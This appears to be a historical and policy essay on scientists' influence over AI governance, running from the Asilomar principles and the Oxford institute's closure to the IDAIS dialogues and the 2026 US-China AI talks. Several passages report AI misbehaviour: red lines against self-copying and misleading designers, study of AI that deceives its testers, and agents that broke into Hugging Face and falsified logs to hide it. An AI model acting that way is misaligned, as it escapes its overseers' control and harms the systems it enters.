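The meeting's clearest result was money for research. Elon Musk, who spoke there, gave FLI $10 million later that month, which FLI distributed to researchers through a competition. Ough calls Musk's money the first major funding for work on AI safety. FHI's staff won $1.8 million in the first round. The link between the meeting and the funding is short and well documented, although the result was more research rather than a policy.

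Two years later, FLI invited about 160 people to Asilomar, the site of the recombinant DNA conference. They included Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and researchers from Google, Facebook and Apple. The philosophers included Bostrom, Price and David Chalmers. FLI published most of the talks, but only with the speakers' approval. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, an academic research centre and Open Philanthropy.

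This time the organisers wanted an agreed text. They collected existing proposals, condensed them into a list of principles and asked participants for changes before the meeting. Small groups then revised the list at Asilomar, sometimes producing several versions of the same principle, and everyone voted on each version. FLI kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

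Under a 90% rule, about 16 of 160 people could block any principle. More participants than that worked for AI companies, so a principle that would clearly have cost the companies money had little chance of surviving. Under the final list, teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but the list does not define the standards or specify who would check them. AI systems that improve themselves must face "strict safety and control measures", which are also undefined.

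People who voted for the same principle could hold different beliefs. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, agreed that people should not assume an upper limit on what AI could do. But he disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. The participants did not meet Haas's test for an epistemic community, because they did not share beliefs about what would cause the harm.

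### From the principles to a resolution

FLI says that others recognise the Asilomar AI Principles as "formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar AI Principles*). More than a dozen groups later published their own principles. But many companies and governments were becoming interested in AI at the time, and these groups might have written similar lists without Asilomar.

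The most direct link between the meeting and a government is in California. In August 2018 the state's legislature endorsed all 23 principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) presented this as an important addition to its list of supporters. The resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses support for the principles "as guiding values" and orders only that the chief clerk send copies to the resolution's author.

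Nobody voted against the original California resolution on the Asilomar AI Principles. When a member proposed a nearly identical one in 2023, no organisation registered support or opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The Assembly approved it by 74 votes to none and sent it to the state Senate, where it was referred to a committee, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023). Lobbyists in California fight over almost any bill that would cost their clients money, so the lack of registered positions suggests that they expected the resolution to change nothing.

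In 2024 the same legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. This time OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though all three had research leaders among the signatories of the Asilomar principles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the following year he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

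### Researchers who could threaten to leave

AI researchers had another source of power in these years. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes their success in several disputes with their employers and governments to a coherent shared culture and to competition among companies for a small number of skilled people. The first explanation comes from the theory of epistemic communities and the second from the study of workplace bargaining. Belfield worked at CSER, so he was partly assessing his own circle.

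The best-known dispute fits his account. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let it lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. AI researchers could threaten to take their skills to a rival, and a company that lost a few dozen of them might fall behind. Researchers at Pugwash could advise their governments but could hardly make that threat.

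Belfield thought that future success would depend on both conditions lasting, and later events suggest he was right to be cautious. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons. Scarcity has also given researchers only limited power, which works best when they agree and their demands cost the company little. The Pentagon contract was a small part of Google's business, but by 2023 some researchers were asking companies to stop the work that made them valuable, and many of their colleagues wanted to continue it.

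### The letter, the statement and the British summit

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to step in if the laboratories would not pause. It quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with great care, because it could transform life on Earth. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, and the letter made news around the world, but no major laboratory paused.

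The molecular biologists' 1974 pause had worked under much easier conditions, since it covered only a few experiments for a few months and almost nobody stood to lose money. FLI was asking rival companies to stop their main work at the same time, though none of them had a way to check that the others had stopped.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. All three had been at Asilomar in 2017, but nobody has shown that the conference changed their minds, and Hassabis had been discussing these dangers since at least 2011. The statement also required much less of them than the letter had, because it recommended no specific action.

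Some supporters credit these documents with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The dates make a simple version of this claim unlikely:

- On 24 April, a month after the letter, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI.
- On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies.
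- On 30 May the statement appeared.
- On 7 June Sunak announced the summit.

Sunak was therefore hearing directly from the companies before the statement came out. He also had other reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a subject that every government had to discuss, and he wanted Britain, now outside the European Union, to play a leading part in regulating it. Britain would probably have launched some initiative on AI without either document.

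The warnings probably had more effect on the initiative's focus. The April announcement was largely about helping British industry, but from June the taskforce, under a new chairman, concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems. The summit also concentrated on these dangers. If the government had heard only from economists and civil rights lawyers, it would probably have chosen jobs or discrimination instead.

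British officials had also heard the argument before. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the British Parliament invited to speak. In 2021 researchers from Oxford and Cambridge helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, and several junior FHI researchers worked in government on secondment. Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations that year, which Sandberg counts as influence, but the speech was about climate change. None of these examples includes a rule that FHI changed.

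The researchers who took government jobs may have mattered more. Jade Leung, who was on FHI's governance team in 2017 and helped write *Future Proof*, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, the permanent body that grew out of the taskforce. Like the arms controllers who joined Kennedy's administration, an expert inside government could help decide what it did.

| Event | Attention gained | Rules or institutions changed |
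|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Almost 1,800 AI researchers had endorsed them by 2023 | No binding rule |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Tens of thousands of signatures and worldwide news coverage | No pause |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | The heads of three leading companies signed | None directly |
| British summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration | A British institute that tests AI models, but no legal duties for companies |

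The British institute is the only substantial entry in the last column. The government had promised its initial funding before the statement appeared, so the philosophers and scientists can claim some credit for the institute's purpose but much less for its creation.

### Money and its sources

The early FHI was short of money, as Pugwash had been. Pugwash's American branch thought in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, and it usually had about half of that. Some FHI researchers took on less relevant work to bring in money. For example, the insurer Amlin gave £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers' reliance on the same risk models could cause a financial crisis. The study was useful but far from FHI's main interests.

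Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, argued in 2019 that such shortages were mostly over. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* he put Pugwash's $50,000 at roughly $500,000 in current money, and found it hard to imagine an influential series of conferences among top scientists struggling to raise that much each year. His own foundation was a large part of the reason money had become easier to raise. In 2018 it granted FHI £13.3 million, enough to run the American branch of Pugwash for more than thirty years and about three times what FHI had received from its main donors up to 2016.

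FHI's later history supports Karnofsky, since a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent because the university restricted hiring. During the pandemic a donor offered to pay for a larger version of FHI's Covid-19 forecasting project, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept the money. However, Karnofsky was writing about conferences that were already influential. Pugwash was not yet influential in 1957, and a new group whose views do not appeal to existing donors may still find it hard to begin.

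The new money also came from very few people. Open Philanthropy's two large grants make up roughly two-thirds of the major funding that Sandberg lists for FHI's whole history. Tallinn and Musk each helped to pay for FLI, and several of these donors had close ties to AI companies:

- Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic.
- Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic in the same round.
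- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board.
- Musk helped to found OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking for a pause and also incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

There is little evidence that these donors told researchers what to conclude. Sandberg says that Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money left FHI free to choose its own work, whereas Amlin's was for a particular subject. Tallinn and the others could also say that they invested to have some influence over safety. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a donor with shares in one laboratory wants all laboratories to be safer or only wants that laboratory's rivals to slow down.

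A donor can also distort a field without interfering with anyone, by funding people who already share the donor's views. Suppose ten equally competent researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. Their average is about 8%. If a donor funds the three who are most worried, a minister who consults the funded experts will hear an average of 20%, even though each expert gives an honest opinion. The donor may have picked the three who are right, but the minister cannot tell that from their agreement with one another.

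A field that depends on a few donors can also lose much of its funding at once. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, was planning very large gifts to the same causes, and many people from FHI's building travelled to the Bahamas to discuss them. His business collapsed that autumn amid a huge fraud. The expected gifts were lost, and the collapse damaged the reputations of people associated with him.

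FLI escaped some of these problems by luck. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ether and had been a guest at Asilomar in 2017, gave it several hundred million dollars' worth of another cryptocurrency. The gift left FLI dependent on one person's generosity, but no longer on major owners of AI companies. FLI has since criticised those companies much more openly.

### Narrow, speculative or too close to industry

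Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make the fullest case against the Asilomar principles. They object that FLI used a closed meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority, and to let industry define the terms of regulation. The public could then only react to what the experts had agreed. They also report that veterans of the 1975 conference met again in 2000 and concluded that its model no longer suited biology, partly because commercial interests had become so strong. Commercial interests were far stronger in AI in 2017 than they had been in biology in 2000.

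Some of their evidence does not fully support their conclusion. They say much of the conference was about ways to circumvent regulation, but the question in the programme was how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. Only five of the 23 principles deal with long-term issues. The guests also included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, a Human Rights Watch campaigner and Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry.

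Blue and Hogan are persuasive on the main point. They put attendance at over 1,000, about six times the number on FLI's list, so the group that wrote the principles was even narrower than they thought. The long-term principles also mattered more than their number suggests, because FLI used one of them in 2023 to justify a pause that many endorsers of that principle would not support.

The organisers could reply that a meeting about AI without the people who build it would have achieved less. Private companies own the most advanced AI systems, whereas governments owned the weapons that Pugwash discussed. Contact with these companies also spread the concern to people who could act on it. Jan Leike, for example, worked at FHI before he helped develop a widely used method of training AI models on human feedback, and later led work on AI safety at OpenAI.

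But the same contact may have sped up the development of the technology that the organisers feared. Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and that December they helped found OpenAI. Altman, another founder, had called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. OpenAI might well have existed without the book or the conference. But if the meetings created the field of AI safety, they may also have persuaded ambitious people that very powerful AI was possible and that they should be the ones to build it.

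Another common complaint is that these dangers are speculative. That complaint is weaker now than it was in 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT made advanced AI a routine subject for governments. But faster progress in AI does not show that a particular extinction scenario is correct, and Weld's worries about jobs and terrorism have also become more pressing.

### Why the Oxford institute closed

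By 2019 FHI had about 40 staff and had outgrown the philosophy faculty that housed it. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued papers in respected journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI also wanted to hire quickly and from many disciplines, but university rules made this difficult. Its staff invented a unit of administrative effort called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write before they could spend one small grant.

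The university had complaints too. FHI's staff used the wrong email system, travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. These were small matters, but Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more independence, which apparently annoyed the university. The governance team left in 2021 and became a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned the same year and wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and neglected relations with the university.

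In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had sent in 1996 became public. He apologised, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

According to Bostrom, Oxford told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. The university has said only that it regularly reviews its research structures. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain the decline, though it may have made the institute harder to save. The faculty did not oppose all such work, since in 2024 it still housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic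 style.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said in its closing statement that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that were once studied only on the margins of a philosophy department. This is largely true, and it made FHI's closure less serious than it would have been in 2010. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk remained at Cambridge, which made it part of a larger Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023.

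FLI has grown to more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and it now relies much less on voluntary principles. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called for legislation. In September FLI and six governments sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Participants at Asilomar had agreed in 2017 that countries should avoid an arms race in such weapons, but almost ten years later treaty negotiations had not begun.

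## Scientists' dialogues and expert panels on AI since 2023

In October 2023 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to discuss how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which supporters often compare to Pugwash. Four more had followed by late 2026. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. There is little public evidence that the scientists' meetings helped bring about this agreement, although the timing is consistent with it.

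### Who runs the dialogues and who attends

According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, four computer scientists started the series: Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the second and third statements, according to the list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

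The Chinese participants probably have better access to their leaders than the Western ones. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who attended the Venice meeting, chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Bengio and Hinton work in Canada, and President Trump has rejected the kind of regulation they recommend. In the 1960s the situation was almost the reverse. The American group that met Soviet scientists to discuss missile defence included Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser. Historians still argue about how much the Soviet scientists could tell Brezhnev.

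FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting jointly with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The project grew into the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that became independent in 2025. The forum also does research and advises other groups on international cooperation, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

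Some of the dialogues' money comes from the Packard Foundation, whose fortune was made in electronics. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. After adjusting for inflation, the first grant alone is more than half of what the American branch of Pugwash thought it needed each year in 1963. The Berggruen Institute, a private research institute, hosted the 2024 meeting in its Venice building. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the institute's own magazine, Noema, then called the result the group's "most substantive" consensus so far.

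Participants spent the first day of the three-day Venice meeting discussing early warning thresholds, government safety institutes, verification and international governance, and those discussions became the basis of a statement that the scientists signed, Tsinghua University reports. This method is more public than that of Paul Doty's group in the 1960s, when nobody had to sign anything. A published text gives officials and journalists something to quote. But signatories must be comfortable with their own governments reading it, so the statements may leave out what participants found hardest to say at home.

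### What the statements asked for

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of the most capable models, independent audits, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body of safety authorities, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
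| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can check, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Action on the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems |

Under the Beijing red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, or give people substantial help in building weapons of mass destruction. It also should not carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things. The same statement said that scientific and governmental coordination in the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", according to Silicon UK. Historians of Pugwash would be more cautious about crediting scientific coordination.

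Participants in the Venice meeting set out to decide how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They proposed requiring developers to show their own government that a system would not cross those lines. An international body could later check whether each country enforced its rules, and countries could bar products that broke global standards from their markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also asks experts and safety authorities to establish "incident reporting and contingency plans".

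It is hard to prove that an AI system is safe. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and the system never misbehaves, a standard statistical rule lets the developer be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If people then use the system a million times a day, it could still fail 3,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The Shanghai meeting dealt with AI systems that deceive their testers, which would make test results much less informative. The scientists' request for research on verification was therefore probably as important as the red lines, though it attracted less attention.

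The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The World AI Conference opened there on 26 July with a speech by Li Qiang, China's premier. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes it as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. The timing made it easy for the scientists to meet officials, but it does not show what any official learned from them.

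There are a few signs that institutions have noticed the statements. For example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the first two. However, citing a statement takes little effort, and no government has adopted the red lines as law.

### Other unofficial talks, and the promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have unofficial channels besides IDAIS. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security centre at Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, a mediation group organised private talks in Geneva between Chinese experts and people from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. IDAIS, which is led mainly by academics, has found it harder to involve companies.

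Supporters of such talks can point to one agreement between leaders. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. IDAIS is an unlikely source of this agreement because the three statements it had issued by then dealt mainly with how developers build and release AI systems. The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua are a more likely source because they dealt with military AI from the start.

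But the American half of the agreement has a simpler explanation. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment publicly in 2022. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to follow, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. China's reasons for accepting are less clear. Unofficial talks may have helped Chinese specialists to understand the proposal and tell their government that it was not a trap, but no public record shows anyone giving such advice. China also gave up very little, since there is no sign that it wanted to let software launch its missiles.

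### Two panels that governments created

Scientists can also advise governments on AI through official panels. The International AI Safety Report began at the British summit of 2023, and the British government chose Bengio to chair it. Its advisory panel represents 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, according to *Shaping Global AI Safety* by AI Forum New Zealand, one of about 80 organisations invited to contribute to the first full report. Governments' representatives could comment on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report decided its content.

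The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

| | IDAIS | International AI Safety Report | United Nations panel |
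|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The organisers | Britain chose the chair, who led the writers. Governments choose the advisory panel | The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who decides the wording | The scientists who sign | The writers, after comments from governments and others | The panel's members |
| May it recommend policy? | Yes | No | No |

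Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and tends to soften the text, but governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. The two official AI panels don't use this procedure. Their authors had more freedom, but governments may be less committed to the findings. When the General Assembly voted on the United Nations panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two against, one of them the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

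The rule against recommending policy in the report does not stop Bengio from recommending it elsewhere. He can set out the evidence as chair, with the authority of an official report, and then recommend red lines as a member of IDAIS, an unofficial group. Critics could fairly reply that the report and the IDAIS recommendations, like the warnings about mirror life, are not independent of each other.

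### The American-Chinese dialogue of 2026

The official talks between China and the United States began as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In 1958, by contrast, the American and Soviet governments sent physicists and seismologists to Geneva before they began to negotiate a nuclear test ban.

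On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that the talks cover only machines far more capable than people.

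Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the promise of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the much vaguer Chinese account, Xi said only that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

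The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was separate from the next round of the dialogue, which UDN reported both sides had confirmed for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) also described the round as due that month. There is no public confirmation yet that it took place.

### Whether the experts brought the talks about

Some of what the governments agreed in 2026 resembles what the scientists had requested:

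- The Venice statement asked for incident reporting two years before the governments agreed on an incident channel.
- The first and third IDAIS statements wanted outsiders to check advanced models. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
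- The London declaration was about loss of control, and both presidents now say that humans must stay in control.

A policy's resemblance to the scientists' statements is weak evidence of their influence when the idea is obvious. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and officials who worry about a new kind of accident could easily think of another. Testing a product before its release is also an obvious idea. Stronger evidence would be the governments adopting an unusual proposal from the statements, such as making access to their markets depend on compliance with safety rules, but they have not done so.

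That summer's security incidents explain the channel better. In July, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both cases as examples of the risk and quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country.

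Bessent's own explanation is consistent with this. Before the September summit, he said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks that included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Relations were also improving. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, with AI as one of many subjects on their agenda, alongside tariffs and farm purchases.

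The nearest thing to a link with unofficial talks is an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster, republished in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The writer had spoken to core participants in American-Chinese Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer, a Californian state senator and people close to the Chinese negotiators. The article says that a policy window has opened and that both sides are willing to cooperate. The writer expects the November round to cover a shared classification of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. This shows that Track II participants were close enough to the official process for an informed journalist to consult them. But he did so after the governments had decided to talk, and he does not say that the participants had persuaded anyone.

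I think the incidents probably created the demand for a channel, and the scientists' earlier work helped officials understand the problem somewhat better. Biologists can more credibly claim credit for the footnote on mirror organisms in American policy, which is a more specific result than any the AI scientists can point to.

Experts may have more influence over the details, which are still undecided. The White House document does not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or which agencies would run it. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need technical staff.

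Technical staff matter because a warning is useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose an AI agent from one country shuts down a hospital in the other, and the victim's government thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. The first government calls to say that it was an accident. Suppose it would say so 90% of the time after a real accident, and 60% of the time after a deliberate attack. The chance that the attack was deliberate is then

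(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%

The call has achieved little. Now suppose the caller also sends technical records of what the agent did, and that after a deliberate attack it could fake these convincingly only 10% of the time. Replacing 0.6 with 0.1 brings the chance that the attack was deliberate down to about 5%. Scientists from both countries could try to decide in advance which records would be convincing and how to share them without revealing secrets, even if the governments have not yet agreed on anything else.

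### The letter, the paper and the accord

Scientists also tried to influence policy in 2026 by publishing, but the effect of this is even harder to trace. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If politicians became more worried that summer, the letter and the attack are both possible causes. The attack is the more likely one, because it was a break-in at a real company and earlier letters had asked for restraint without getting it.

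In September Hinton, Bengio and scientists at AI companies published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research produce better systems at a rapidly increasing rate. The paper came out too close to the Washington summit to have started the talks, which officials had already been preparing. It may matter more for later rounds. The company scientists' involvement is significant because they are much better placed than university professors to know how much research AI systems already do inside the companies.

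The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House at the end of September is voluntary. It includes outside auditors, which the scientists had also requested in the Ditchley statement, but they wanted governments to make audits compulsory. Outside audits are a familiar remedy, so the idea need not have come from the scientists. A voluntary accord fits Trump's views much better than theirs. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

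### How far the comparison with Pugwash holds

Supporters of the comparison have a reasonable case. The two most powerful countries in AI distrust each other, but neither wants to suffer an accident or be blamed for one. Their scientists read the same papers and can often understand each other better than their diplomats can. The meetings cost very little compared with the harm they might help prevent.

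Supporters of IDAIS can also ask critics to be patient. Official Soviet policy had not visibly changed three years after the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came more than eight years after the conference. IDAIS was three years old in October 2026, so its lack of a clear success is little evidence that it has failed. But AI changes faster than missiles did. In October 2018, eight years earlier, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. An agreement that takes eight years to reach may deal with a technology that no longer exists.

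**Companies hold the knowledge.** Many of the American scientists at Pugwash had worked on weapons or advised the government about them. The most advanced AI systems, however, belong to private companies, and a professor cannot examine a model that a company has not released. Some company scientists have attended private talks, but they must protect commercial secrets, and American export controls limit what they may share with Chinese colleagues.

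**Commercial gain makes AI harder to limit than missile defence.** A missile defence brought its owner no income, and by 1969 the Soviet leaders may have been glad to stop paying for one. A company that delays an AI system loses customers to its rivals, and its government may lose tax revenue and military advantages. This is a powerful objection to any agreement to slow down, but a much weaker one to an incident channel, which costs the companies little. It suggests that scientists will have most success with measures that do not reduce profits.

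**Limits are hard to verify.** George Rathjens told his Soviet hosts in 1967 that one could count submarines while they were being built, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The Ditchley statement recommended monitoring large data centres, which are easier to find, and a treaty could limit the computing power used to train a model. Unlike a limit of 100 interceptors, however, such a limit would weaken with time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit and still build a system that would have needed eight times the limit when the treaty was signed.

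**Many of the scientists work for AI companies.** Critics say that people with salaries and shares at stake cannot speak freely about their employer's main product. This is true of some of them, but the contrast with the Cold War is less sharp than the critics suggest. Every Soviet participant at Pugwash worked for the state and needed its permission to travel, yet some changed their minds and argued at home for limits on weapons. An employee can also be better placed than an independent critic to influence a company. A senior scientist who returns from a meeting may be able to persuade the head of the company, who can change its plans without a legislature's approval.

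Scholars also disagree about what the balance of power implies. Evangelista lists the Soviet Union's progress towards parity with the United States among the reasons for arms control in the 1970s, since neither side could expect an agreement to freeze it in second place. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States still leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both could be right, because a leader who feels safely ahead may be willing to discuss accidents but refuse any limit that would help his rival catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very,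 very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The comparison therefore works best for accidents, which are roughly what the governments have begun to discuss. It works worst for limits on what companies may build, and several of the scientists' requests are for such limits.

### Three lessons that Matthijs Maas drew in 2019

Matthijs Maas, a technology governance researcher, compared military AI with nuclear weapons in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He drew three lessons, and events since then have supported some more than others.

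His first lesson was that countries can slow the spread of a weapon by turning norms into institutions. So far there is more evidence of norms than of institutions. The United States and China promised in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they extended that promise to all major military operations, if Bessent's account is accurate. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the extended promise is unwritten and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Meanwhile, the United States has relied on restricting exports of advanced chips to slow China down, and it tightened those restrictions again on 16 November.

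The second lesson was that organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. IDAIS is a fairer test of this than the 2017 Asilomar conference, because its participants agree on much more about what could go wrong and what governments should do. They have also kept the same core group and developed their proposals from one meeting to the next. But nobody has yet traced a government's decision to IDAIS, so the lesson remains plausible but unproven.

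Maas's third lesson, that many military AI systems would be prone to "normal accidents", has held up best. The sociologist Charles Perrow used this term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. A safety measure can cause such an accident by making the system more complicated. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a safety exercise, which is close to what the theory predicts, although it involved civilian rather than military systems.

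Maas concluded from this that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If he is right, the agreement that Bessent described offers less protection than it seems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who must approve 60 targets an hour has one minute for each, and will usually have little to go on except those recommendations.
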